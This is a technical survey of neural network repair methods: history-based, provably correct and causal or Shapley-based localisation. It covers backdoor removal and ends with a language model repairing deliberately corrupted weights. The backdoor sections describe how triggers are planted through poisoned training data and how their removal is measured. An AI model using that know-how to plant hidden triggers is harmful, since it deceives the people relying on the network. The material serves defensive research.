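When a program stops working, a developer often searches its saved versions for the change that broke it. Saving a network's weights after each epoch of training produces a similar series of versions. *NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) uses these versions to choose which weights to repair.

NeuRecover compares the last two versions and looks for two groups of inputs: regressed inputs, which the earlier version got right and the later one gets wrong, and improved inputs, for which the opposite is true. It then makes lists of the weights with the largest gradients and the largest forward contributions for each group, and of the weights that changed most between the versions. It selects a weight if

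- it is on both lists for the regressed inputs,
- it is among the weights that changed most, and
- it is not on both lists for the improved inputs.

Suppose the classifier still recognised the seven correctly one epoch earlier, when *w* was 0.7. Since *w* has dropped to 0.4, it may have caused the error. But if *w* also matters a lot for images that the network has only just learned to recognise, NeuRecover does not change it. A particle swarm then searches for new values of the selected weights, as in the first version of Arachne.

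The model's history adds information that failing and passing inputs alone cannot provide. For each regressed input, the earlier version's weights are close to the current ones and give the right answer. One or more of the differences between the two versions must have caused the regression, which is a much stronger clue than a large gradient.

The clue is less useful for a network than for a program, however. A developer's change usually affects a few lines, while an epoch of training can change every weight. The clue also applies only to errors that the network did not make one epoch earlier. These were between 7% and 41% of all errors on the test images in the classifiers that Tokui and colleagues trained for ten epochs. Regressions are also a normal part of training. One photograph classifier lost about 488 correct answers in its last epoch and gained 477, so undoing that epoch would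 have produced a net gain of only about 11. NeuRecover also does not test whether the weights it selects caused the regressions. One could test this by setting only those weights back to their old values.

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on three network designs, each with three image collections. They compared it with their own version of the 2019 Arachne, whose code was not public. NeuRecover made the networks fail on at most 9.2% of the inputs they had previously handled correctly, while Arachne made them fail on up to 39.7%.

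Most of this improvement had little to do with the history. Tokui and colleagues had also changed the fitness formula to use the share of inputs that a patch fixes and the share it keeps intact, instead of the counts. When they put the old formula back, the share of newly broken inputs rose in eight of the nine cases, for one clothes classifier from 1.3% to 14.2%. Ignoring the improved inputs raised this share in seven cases, but only to 2.2% for the same classifier. Dropping the requirement that a weight has changed a lot raised the share in five cases and lowered it in four, which is about what chance would produce.

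They also compared NeuRecover with retraining from scratch, after adding the misclassified inputs and some correctly classified ones from the repair set to the training data. Retraining fixed more errors in all nine cases, and in three of them it also caused fewer new errors. It raised overall accuracy in all nine, while NeuRecover did so in only two.

NeuRecover looked better when the task was to fix one type of error. On a photograph classifier that misclassified 339 cats, the three methods did as follows:

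| Method | Misclassified cats fixed | Previously correct images broken |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Arachne (2019 version) | 33.2% | 3.7% |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% |

NeuRecover fixed about 16 cat images and broke about 40 images across all classes. Overall accuracy still rose slightly because the method also happened to fix other images. Tokui and colleagues present it as a conservative choice for companies that have to investigate every new failure, no matter how many old ones are fixed.

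### Repair without newly broken inputs

Some customers expect an update to break nothing. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to meet this requirement at Fujitsu, where NeuRecover originated. Their network sorts pictures of cars into seven classes and is meant for security applications. They divided 10,186 images into training, validation, repair and test sets.

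Nobody had recorded the training history, so they used a simpler tool, NeuRecoverLite. It selects weights that matter for failing inputs but not for passing ones, which makes it similar to Arachne. Half of its particles start from the original weights, so the search can always keep the model unchanged. One setting gives a patch no credit if it breaks even one passing input in the repair set.

Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each, on three tasks.

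| Task | Overall accuracy preserved? | Newly broken inputs avoided? |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | yes | no |
| Front and back views | yes | yes |
| Front and back views, rare in training but common later | yes | yes, with even fewer repairs |

"Newly broken" here covers only images of the kind under repair, such as front and back views. Damage to other images shows up only in the overall accuracy. Nakagawa and colleagues also adjusted the settings by hand and report the ones that broke the fewest test images, so the same patches might well break images in a fresh set.

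When no newly broken inputs were allowed in either the training or the test data, the number of repairs was typically zero or one, and some settings left the weights almost unchanged. Errors on partly hidden cars were the hardest to repair without breaking other inputs, perhaps because a car can be hidden in so many ways.

Protecting more passing inputs did not help either. When Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the number of these inputs from 500 to 1,000 in the task with front and back views, the patches broke more test images. The researchers attribute this to the fitness formula, which uses the share of passing inputs that still pass after the patch. With 1,000 inputs, each newly broken one lowers the fitness score half as much as it does with 500.

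## Repair with a proof: PRDNN and its successors

Nakagawa and colleagues could count the test images that a patch broke, but they could not guarantee that it wouldn't break others. When a search like theirs or Arachne's finds no patch, one may still exist. Constraint-based program repair handles failure better, because a solver like SemFix's either returns a solution or reports that there is none. Several groups have since written constraints of the same kind for neural network weights.

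### Tests as inequalities

In the Tcas function the unknown was an expression. In a network it is a list of numbers, which makes the conditions simpler. Suppose the last layer has a single output with weights (1, −1) and receives the inputs (2, 1). It outputs 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, but the output should be 0 or less. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the changes to the two weights, a patch has to satisfy

2(1 + *d*₁) + (−1 + *d*₂) ≤ 0,  or  2*d*₁ + *d*₂ ≤ −1.

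Infinitely many patches do. It seems sensible to take the smallest, but which one that is depends on how one measures size:

| Measure of size | New weights | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no patch) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean length, √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²) | (0.6, −1.2) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Summed absolute change | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest single change | (0.67, −1.33) | 0 | 0.67 |

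All three patches work, but no step of the calculation located a fault. The summed measure puts the whole patch on the first weight because that weight's input is twice as large, so changing the weight has twice the effect. The other two measures spread the patch over both weights.

Each patch also changes the output for another input, (1, 0). If that output was right and must stay at 1 or more, one can add the inequality 1 + *d*₁ ≥ 1. All three measures then give the weights (1, −2), so the patch changes only the second weight, which the summed measure had previously left unchanged.

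A digit classifier needs nine inequalities for each image, since the score for the right digit must be at least as high as each of the other nine. They are all linear in the weights of the last layer. A linear program, in which the constraints and the quantity to minimise are both linear, can therefore find the patch with the smallest summed change or the smallest largest change. (Euclidean length is not linear and needs a different solver.)

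A small change in the weights can still change a network's behaviour greatly. In *Minimal modifications of deep neural networks using verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) used a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, to look for the smallest changes to a network. Among other tasks, they removed watermarks, which are images that a network has learned to label in a peculiar way. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, later tested the repaired digit classifiers on ordinary digits. Accuracy fell from 96.8% in the original network to 87.5% after the removal of one watermark, 57.1% after five and 6.7% after 25.

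### Why an inner layer is harder

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difficulty with a tiny network. For inputs *x* between 0 and 2 it amounts to two neurons:

*A* = max(0, *x*),  *B* = max(0, *x* − 1),  output = *B* − *A*.

The output is −0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and −1 at *x* = 1.5. Neuron *B* is off up to *x* = 1 and on beyond it. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, in which the output follows a straight line.

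Raising *B*'s weight from 1 to 2 turns its sum into 2*x* − 1. The line becomes steeper where *B* is on, but *B* also switches on earlier, at *x* = 0.5. At *x* = 0.75, the output stays the same until the weight reaches 1.33, then begins to rise. A change in an inner layer can switch neurons on or off in that layer and every later one, differently for each test, and a solver would have to consider all the combinations. The problem is NP-hard even for one layer, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the method of Goldberger and colleagues repaired only three inputs of a small aircraft network in a few days.

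### Separating the switches from the values

PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, makes two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second computes the values. If a neuron is on in the first copy, the matching neuron in the second outputs its weighted sum, even if that sum is negative. Otherwise it outputs zero. Before any repair the two copies are identical, so together they behave exactly like the original network.

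A patch changes one layer in the second copy, so it cannot move any switch. With all switches fixed, the output for a given input is linear in the weights of that layer. Let *a* be the change to *A*'s weight, and *b* and *c* the changes to *B*'s weight and bias. Then

output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5*a*,

output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* + *c*.

Sotoudeh and Thakur require the first output to lie between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. The patch with the smallest summed change is *a* = 0.6, *b* = 1.13 and *c* = 0, and it gives −0.8 and −0.2. The second copy is essential because in an ordinary network these weights would switch *B* on at 0.47, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.73, outside the allowed range.

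The linear program returns the smallest patch for the chosen layer or proves that no patch to that layer's values will work. For single inputs, the method also works with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The second copy replaces each such function with its tangent at the value from the first copy.

The drawbacks are that the patched network has twice as many weights and, as Fu and Li object, that its output has jumps, so two almost identical inputs can get very different answers. In the original example, the output is −1 on both sides of *x* = 1. After the patch, it is −1.6 just below 1 and −0.47 just above, because *B* still switches on at 1 but no longer starts from zero.

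### From points to regions

A test covers one input, but a safety rule usually covers infinitely many. PRDNN can enforce some of these rules because the network's output is made up of straight pieces. If a straight piece lies between −0.8 and −0.4 at both ends, it lies in that range all the way along. To keep the output in this range for every *x* from 0.5 to 1.5, PRDNN only has to constrain the ends of the two pieces, at 0.5, at 1 from the left, at 1 from the right, and at 1.5. The smallest patch that does this is *a* = −0.2, which gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7 at those ends.

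With more inputs, the pieces become polygons and then higher-dimensional solids, and the constraints apply to their corners. The method requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and a list of all the linear regions. The expected number of regions grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the regions' dimension. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the list only for lines and flat slices.

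### What the patches did

Their largest test used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, reduced to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of 752 unaltered photographs from a collection that such networks often misclassify. PRDNN could correct all 752 by patching any one of seven layers. It proved that two other layers allowed no such patch, and it ran out of time on one more. Patching the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the repair set alone, also corrected all 752 images but lowered that accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on its settings. The comparison slightly favors PRDNN, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same roughly 500 ordinary photographs they used to measure the loss.

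In the second test, a digit classifier had to recognise digits in fog. Each line in the repair set ran from a clear image to a foggy version of it, and the label had to stay the same along the whole line. The results for 100 lines were:

| Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Accuracy gained on unseen foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 minutes |
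| PRDNN, third layer | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 1.6 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3.1 seconds |

Fine-tuning with a suitable learning rate generalised much better than the provable patches and did little more damage than the better of them. It failed badly when the learning rate was wrong, and on 50 lines its accuracy stayed close to chance. PRDNN has no learning rate to set, though the user still has to choose a layer.

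The third test used ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. One network violated a rule that allows either of two advisories throughout a five-dimensional region. PRDNN could not handle five-dimensional regions or rules that allow alternatives. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore took ten two-dimensional slices of the region and required the repaired network to give whichever of the two allowed advisories the original network had scored higher. They made this choice separately at each corner of a linear region, but the proof needs the same choice at all its corners, since a third advisory could otherwise score highest between them. Their description does not mention this condition. The repair succeeded only in the last layer, where it took 21 seconds. It introduced no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly, while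 fine-tuning introduced 650.

### A patch with a border: REASSURE

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, changes no existing weight. It builds a small extra network and adds its output to that of the original. Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output,

max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 1) + max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂),

should stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both neurons are on there, so in this linear region the output is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. A linear program finds the correction −0.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, which lowers 2.6 to 1.7 and the highest value in the region from 3 to 2.

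This correction would do harm outside the region, so REASSURE adds a support network to switch it off there. The support network outputs 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside, and the user sets how steep the drop is. In the example, the correction vanishes for any input that misses one of the region's conditions by 0.1 or more. At (0.2, 0.9) the second neuron's sum is −0.5, which is more than 0.1 below zero, so the output stays at 1.

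REASSURE can always find a patch. Regions that do not touch the repaired one keep their outputs exactly, and neighbouring regions that met the specification still do if the patch's effect drops off steeply enough. The repaired network is still continuous. Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a three-input network related to ACAS Xu with 87 faulty regions. It repaired them all, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. PRDNN also repaired them all, but accuracy fell to 85.6%.

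A patch confined to one region generalises only within that region. On MNIST, REASSURE repaired a network on 100 test images it had misclassified, raising test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so those 100 account for the whole gain. Repairing with PRDNN on the same task lowered accuracy to 96.1%.

The method is limited to ReLU networks, and each patch adds weights, on the order of the number of inputs times the number of conditions that bound the region. The aircraft network needed 66 added weights per region. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons could need about 400,000, more than the classifier itself has, unless most of the conditions are redundant. On AlexNet, a large photograph classifier, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer instead of the input. This makes the patch smaller, but the guarantee then protects only inputs whose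 values in that layer lie outside the patched region, and these images need not look different from the ones being repaired.

### Holding the switches in place: APRNN

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a method that needs only one copy of the network. It adds inequalities that stop neurons from switching between on and off for the inputs under repair. In the example with *A* and *B*, neuron *B* must stay off at 0.5 and on at 1.5. If only these two neurons may change, the smallest patch gives *A* a weight of 1.6 and *B* a weight of 2.2 with a bias of −1.1. *B* now switches on at exactly 0.5, and the outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, as required. The summed change is 1.9, slightly more than PRDNN's 1.73, but the result is an ordinary network without jumps. APRNN can also adjust the biases of all later layers, which often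 allows a smaller patch.

To repair a region, APRNN requires all its corners to have the same activation pattern, so that the network is linear across the whole region. Otherwise, the outputs can be correct at the corners and wrong between them. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the output had to stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. A patch that satisfied this at both ends gave 0.53 for an input of 2, because the function's graph had a bend between them. APRNN first changes the weights to move the bend out of the region and then repairs the corners.

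APRNN accepts any activation function with linear pieces. Hardswish, for instance, is curved between −3 and 3, so APRNN forces each neuron's weighted input sum out of that range. Tao and colleagues report repairs on networks as large as the 152-layer ResNet152. But the added inequalities are stricter than necessary, so when APRNN finds no solution, a patch that changes which piece of the activation function some neurons use may still exist.

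Handling the corners also takes a lot of computation, because a box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 of them. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that for one such box, APRNN needs a linear program with over a billion coefficients, more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. They also found that confining all the changes to the last few layers can badly damage a network. In one case, the network lost nearly 40% of its accuracy after APRNN's patch.

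### Proofs from bounds: ProRepair and VeRe

Ma and colleagues' method, ProRepair, works with bounds, so it does not need to hold switches in place or list corners. If a neuron's sum lies between −1 and 3, its ReLU output lies on or below the straight line from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. This line is easy to pass on to the next layer but inexact, since for a sum of 0 it allows an output of up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. If the bounds for the last layer satisfy the rule, the rule certainly holds. If they do not, either the network breaks the rule or the bounds are too loose.

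ProRepair combines such bounds with ordinary training:

1. Use the bounds to find a likely violation in the region, and run the network to check that it is real.
2. Find a small box of values for an inner layer for which the remaining layers provably give the right answer.
3. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent until the violating input lands in that box.
4. Compute the bounds again. Cut every region that still fails in half, which tightens its bounds, and return to step 1.

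It returns a network only when the bounds prove the rule everywhere, and it stops if it has cut the space into more than 10,000 pieces. Some limit like this is necessary. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks (2023)* examines loops that repair one violation, look for the next and repeat. It proves that these loops end for some simpler models but offers no such proof for neural networks, and it shows that in a more general setting they may never end.

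ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu cases that Ma and colleagues tried, while the best earlier method with a proof repaired 8. ProRepair could also handle regions with 18 times as many dimensions.

Ma and Yang, in *VeRe* (2024), instead use verification to locate the neurons that a repair should change. They also report success on all 36 safety tasks, but Ma and colleagues classify VeRe as a method without a guarantee and note that it needs additional correct data. VeRe's average generalisation was 99.87%, which suggests that a few unseen violations remained, and these might well matter to an aviation authority.

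Provable repair also works on transformers. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur guarantee the right label for every image in a repair set without changing the architecture. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) compute bounds that depend on the new weights, so that a linear program can choose the weights and prove the result in one step. They applied this method to versions of the language model BERT that classify the sentiment of a text.

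### What the proof is about

For a finite repair set, a proof adds less than it seems to, because anyone can run the patched network on the 752 photographs and check its answers. Fine-tuning passed the same check. The linear program also guarantees that the patch is the smallest of its kind, and it can show that some layers allow no such patch. A lookup table that stores the right answers for the 752 images and passes everything else to the old network would satisfy the same specification and break nothing. Tao and colleagues include lookup methods in their comparisons. A weight patch is more useful than a table only if it also corrects similar images, which a proof about the repair set doesn't cover.

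A proof about a region is stronger than testing, since no number of tests can cover infinitely many inputs, but it holds only inside that region. PRDNN provably repaired the network on the ten slices of the region that the ACAS Xu rule covers. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tried the repaired network on 5,466 inputs from other slices of that region, on all of which the network had broken the rule before the repair. It now gave a permitted advisory for 5,176 of them and still broke the rule on 290.

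### Where a specification can come from

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write a rule in terms of the inputs. If the other aircraft is far enough away and slow enough, the network must report no conflict. Nobody can write such a rule for telling cats from dogs in images, because no known condition on pixels separates them.

Most provable repair of image classifiers therefore starts from labelled examples and extends their labels to similar images. The fog experiment assumes that a digit keeps its label as the fog thickens. Repairs against adversarial examples assume that it keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly. These assumptions are reasonable for small changes, but they cover only images similar to those already labelled.

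The problem is worse inside the network, where even a labelled example does not determine what a neuron should output. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) follows SemFix more closely than the other methods do and needs a specification for individual neurons, which it infers from inputs that the network gets right. In the paper's example, the first of two neurons is off and the second is on for every correctly classified input of class 0. Both are on for a misclassified input of the same class, so the first neuron is suspicious. NNrepair then ranks the weights that feed this neuron by how much more they contribute on failing inputs than on passing ones, and a solver finds new values for the top few. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the neuron off and corrects the answer.

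The solver's answer is exact, but it depends on a specification that is a guess. Another input in the same example has the same pattern as a correctly classified input of class 1, yet the network assigns it to class 0. In that case NNrepair has to repair the last layer instead, where the label itself is the specification. It solves for one class at a time to keep the problems small, then combines the resulting networks. Usman and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10.40 percentage points on adversarial images and 45.56 on images with an attacker's trigger, but only 0.20 on ordinary images, probably because ordinary errors share no pattern that a few weights could correct.

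Fairness is unusual because its rules can be stated without knowing the right answers. For example, two loan applicants who differ only in gender should get the same decision. ProF, a repair method from 2025, starts from a person whom the network has treated unfairly and considers a set of inputs around that person. It passes lower and upper limits for every number through the layers, then solves a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The patched network provably treats the entire set alike. On four standard datasets, the repair also worked for up to 95.93% of the full data and 93.16% of all possible inputs, but the proof does not extend to those cases.

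A network that refuses every loan would satisfy this rule, just as the web server that processed no requests passed the test for the attack. The rule is only useful together with a requirement that keeps the decisions sensible, which for loans again means labelled examples.

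## Faults put there on purpose: backdoors and corrupted weights

A method can fail to locate the cause of an ordinary mistake, such as a classifier labelling a cat as a dog, either because the method is poor or because the weights contain no separate fault to find. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, rule out the second reason by damaging a network themselves, so they know what they changed and that undoing it would restore the network. Planted faults are therefore the fairest test of localisation, provided that the method gets no help it would lack in practice.

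When Sohn and colleagues added noise to a single weight to test Arachne, they knew exactly which weight was faulty. The location of a backdoor is less definite. It is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small white square, and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker typically adds images containing the trigger, labelled with the chosen answer, to the training data. The cause of the fault is known, but training may have spread the rule over any number of weights.

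The usual measure of a backdoor is

attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's label / all triggered inputs.

### Holding one neuron still: CARE

DeepFault's suspicious neurons are active when the network is wrong, but they may have nothing to do with the error. CARE, which Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced, tests a neuron's influence by intervening. It holds the neuron at a fixed value β, runs a sample of inputs through the network, and averages the unwanted behaviour *y*:

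causal attribution of neuron *x* at β = E[*y* | do(*x* = β)].

E stands for the average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. For a backdoor, *y* is the network's output for the attacker's label. Suppose that this label is "speed limit". If holding one neuron at 0 gives the label an average probability of 10%, and holding it at 4 gives 70%, the neuron has a strong influence. A neuron for which the two figures are 12% and 13% has almost none. (The formula gives a separate number for each β, and the paper does not spell out how CARE combines them into one ranking.)

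This is an experiment on the network, like a MUSE mutant, so its result is more than a correlation. But a strong influence does not prove that the neuron is faulty, because it may help the network recognise real speed limit signs.

CARE selects the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights with a particle swarm, as the first version of Arachne did. The swarm looks for the lowest value of

fitness = (1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy).

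With α at 0.2, a network with 97% accuracy and 98% attack success scores 0.79. A patch that cuts attack success to 5% and accuracy to 90% scores 0.06. Lower scores are better, so the swarm search would rank the patched network far above the original.

Sun, Sun and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers for traffic signs, digits and clothes, using a white square in the corner as the trigger. CARE reduced attack success from over 98% to under 1%, with almost no loss of accuracy. They also ran the same search on equally many neurons chosen at random or by gradient, and on all the weights for the same length of time. They repeated these comparisons on networks that treated people differently by age, gender or race, which is a learned fault and not a planted one. The averages are:

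| Choice of neurons | Backdoors: cut in attack success | Backdoors: accuracy lost | Unfairness: reduction | Unfairness: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 99.5% | none | 61.9% | 1.5 points |
| Gradient | 27.4% | 0.2 points | 73.6% | 17.8 points |
| Random | 6.4% | 2.3 points | 73.7% | 11.8 points |
| All weights | 36.2% | 0.4 points | 67.8% | 20.1 points |

Success in repairing the backdoors depended almost entirely on choosing the right neurons. Changing random neurons reduced unfairness more than changing the ones CARE chose, but it also lowered accuracy. One reason may be that changes in many places can push a network towards giving nearly everyone the same answer, which counts as fair.

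The backdoor results also have weaknesses. CARE did not have the attacker's trigger, so it used a tool to reconstruct one from the network, and the researchers concede that the reconstruction doesn't look quite like the original. They also used the reconstruction to measure attack success, so the real trigger, a white square, might still work on some images. As the paper describes it, the search measured attack success on the test images too, so the final figures may not come from unseen images. Ma and Yang, who developed VeRe, argue more generally that gradient-based and causal localisation depend heavily on the quality of the failing inputs and on rules of thumb for choosing layers or neurons.

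### Sharing out the blame: INNER and SHARPEN

Testing neurons one at a time is slow, and it can miss neurons that matter only in combination. In *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a model probe, an interpretability technique, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. Their method, INNER, then optimises the neurons it has identified. They report that other repair methods also improve when they start from INNER's neurons. This is better evidence that INNER finds the right neurons than a good result from its own repair step, which might have succeeded with other neurons too.

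*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a method that handles combinations with Shapley values from game theory. A team member's Shapley value is the average amount the member adds to the result, over every order in which the team could assemble.

Suppose that neuron A alone adds 2 to the score for the attacker's label, neuron B alone adds 1, and the two together add 6. If A comes first, it contributes 2 and B contributes the remaining 4. If B comes first, it contributes 1 and A contributes 5. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 and B a value of (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. The two values add up to 6, the whole effect.

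Twenty neurons have more than two quintillion possible orderings, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares each activation with its value on a set of reference images and propagates the contributions back through the network in a single pass.

SHARPEN first ranks layers, then neurons within the highest-ranked layers. Let *S*(*j*) be the approximate Shapley value of activation *j* on a triggered image. Then

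neuron score of *j* = |*S*(*j*) in the faulty network − *S*(*j*) in the clean network|,

layer score = average neuron score in the layer.

In a convolutional layer, SHARPEN traces a suspicious activation back to the grid of weights that produced it. It then multiplies each weight by its input to find which weights contributed most to the activation.

The repair step uses an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. In each round it draws a set of candidate changes from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves the distribution towards the best. It also learns which weights should change together, which a particle swarm does not do. For a set of changes δ, it minimises

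*D*(δ) = *w*₁ × violation / initial violation + *w*₂ × accuracy lost + *w*₃ × activation distance / initial distance + *w*₄ × ‖δ‖².

The activation distance measures how far the network's response to failing inputs is from its original response to ordinary ones. The last term keeps the changes small. A user has to set the four weights *w* and, for backdoors, two more inside the violation term.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger: a visible patch, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image. They compared the methods by

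score = % change in accuracy − % change in attack success.

On one photograph classifier with a patch backdoor, for example, SHARPEN reduced attack success by 99.12% and accuracy by 0.60%, for a score of 98.52. The averages over the three triggers include APRNN, the provable method that holds a network's switches in place:

| Method | Small photographs | Traffic signs | Large photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
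| SHARPEN | 97.8 | 104.6 | 86.6 |
| APRNN | 93.2 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| CARE | 92.2 | 90.1 | −1.4 |
| INNER | 82.4 | 94.0 | 75.4 |

The paper's headline gain for backdoors, 10.56 points over INNER, is the gap on traffic signs. On the two photograph classifiers, SHARPEN leads the next best method by 4.6 and 3.5 points. The INNER figure used to calculate the headline gain also contains an error. For the patch trigger, the paper reports that INNER raised accuracy by 19.86%, but the classifier started at 86.89%, so it would have ended above 100%. Correcting this error would probably increase SHARPEN's lead, but the comparison needs checking.

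On large photographs, CARE took over nine hours just to rank the neurons, while SHARPEN took 12 seconds. CARE's patches then changed almost nothing. These results are the closest thing here to an independent retest of CARE.

SHARPEN did worse on the large photographs. After repair, the watermark attack still succeeded about 13% of the time and the warping attack about 9%. SHARPEN removed the patch backdoor almost completely, but accuracy fell by 11.3%. With ten classes, the classifier would lose roughly that much if it never gave the attacker's label again, even when that label was right. The accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

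On the other two tasks, SHARPEN beat CARE by 5.78 points on adversarial images and beat IDNN, which freezes the outputs of suspicious neurons, by 11.82 points on unfairness.

### How much the clean network gives away

The localisation formula needs a clean network as well as the faulty one. In the backdoor example, the clean one is the network before the attack. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained each classifier for 100 epochs, then for ten more with triggered images added.

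Anyone who still has the clean network can use it instead. If it is available only for diagnosis, it still provides much of the answer, because everything the attack did is contained in the difference between the two sets of weights. SHARPEN has to separate the differences that matter from those that ten more epochs of training would have caused. This is useful, and NeuRecover does something similar with saved versions of a network, but it is much easier than finding a backdoor in a network downloaded from a stranger. SHARPEN also receives real images containing the trigger, while CARE had to reconstruct the trigger in its original tests. CARE's formula doesn't use a clean network either, so some of SHARPEN's lead over CARE may come from the extra information.

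For adversarial images and unfairness, SHARPEN has no earlier, clean network to compare with. The paper describes the general method as comparing inputs that violate the requirement with benign ones. Presumably SHARPEN then runs both kinds of input through the same network and compares the neurons' contributions, as DeepFault compares their activity. But the paper gives no formula for this case, and the published algorithm lists the clean network as a required input.

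SHARPEN did well on these tasks too. It reduced the success of adversarial images by 95.0% and 99.8% on two classifiers, and unfairness by 78% on average. So its localisation may not depend entirely on a clean network. Sun, Chen and colleagues also compared its top-ranked neurons with random ones:

| Fault | Reduction with SHARPEN's neurons | Reduction with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (patch) | 99.1% | 0.5% |
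| Adversarial images | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| Unfairness by race | 90.8% | 36.4% |

As in CARE's tests, repairing randomly chosen neurons does almost nothing against a backdoor but noticeably reduces unfairness. Adversarial weakness is an exception among faults nobody planted, because repairing random neurons failed there too. All the adversarial images for this classifier aimed at one label, "airplane", which makes the fault more like a backdoor than adversarial weakness usually is. The test also used images built to fool the original network, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could fool the repaired one with new images.

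### Eight rows of noise

Fan and colleagues planted a fault at a known location in open language models from the Qwen3.5 family, using sizes from 2 to 27 billion weights. For each token, or fragment of text, these models pass a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, from layer to layer. Each layer adds its results to the hidden state through output matrices, and each row of an output matrix produces one number.

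In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 of 64:

new weight = random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 200σ,

where σ = 0.0111 is the normal spread of the weights in that matrix. After this the copy solved none of 64 practice problems in mathematics. It dropped numbers from the questions, broke off, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

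Fan and colleagues then asked the undamaged 27B model to repair the copy. They told it that some values were corrupted, as might happen in a memory fault, but not which ones. The model could read and change the copy's weights in Python and run the copy up to 20 times to answer problems or report hidden states. It had no access to gradients. Its tools did not include the original weights, and Fan and colleagues checked its code afterwards and found that it had not opened them.

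The session went as follows:

1. The model read the copy's hidden states and found that they grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last. It concluded that the early layers were corrupted.
2. It edited those layers. Its tests showed no improvement, and in one of them the share of answers that ran out of tokens rose from 31% to 69%.
3. It divided the largest weight by the median weight in nearly every output matrix. In layer 30 the ratio was 1,397. In no other matrix was it above 162.3.
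4. It clipped the weights in layer 30 and the first layer at five times the median, which made the copy worse.
5. It clipped at 15 times the median instead, in the damaged matrix and in 19 matrices from layers 0 to 10. The copy began to solve problems, and the model submitted this edit.

The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new mathematics problems, compared with 0% before the repair and 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model had tested its repair only on text, but the repair also worked for images. On 600 problems from six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. On one of these benchmarks, which tests the ability to identify where to click on a screen, accuracy rose from 0% to 89%.

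The localisation was better than the patch. Clipping only the matrix in layer 30 would have brought the copy to 55.0% on the mathematics problems, close to the undamaged model. The other 19 changes therefore lowered the score by 22 points, and on their own they fixed one problem out of 200. Removing needless edits, as GenProg does, would have helped here.

The patch also did not restore the original weights. The clipped rows are still about ten times as large as the originals and do not resemble them. The copy works because its other weights are sufficient without those eight rows once the noise is small enough.

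### One session for each size

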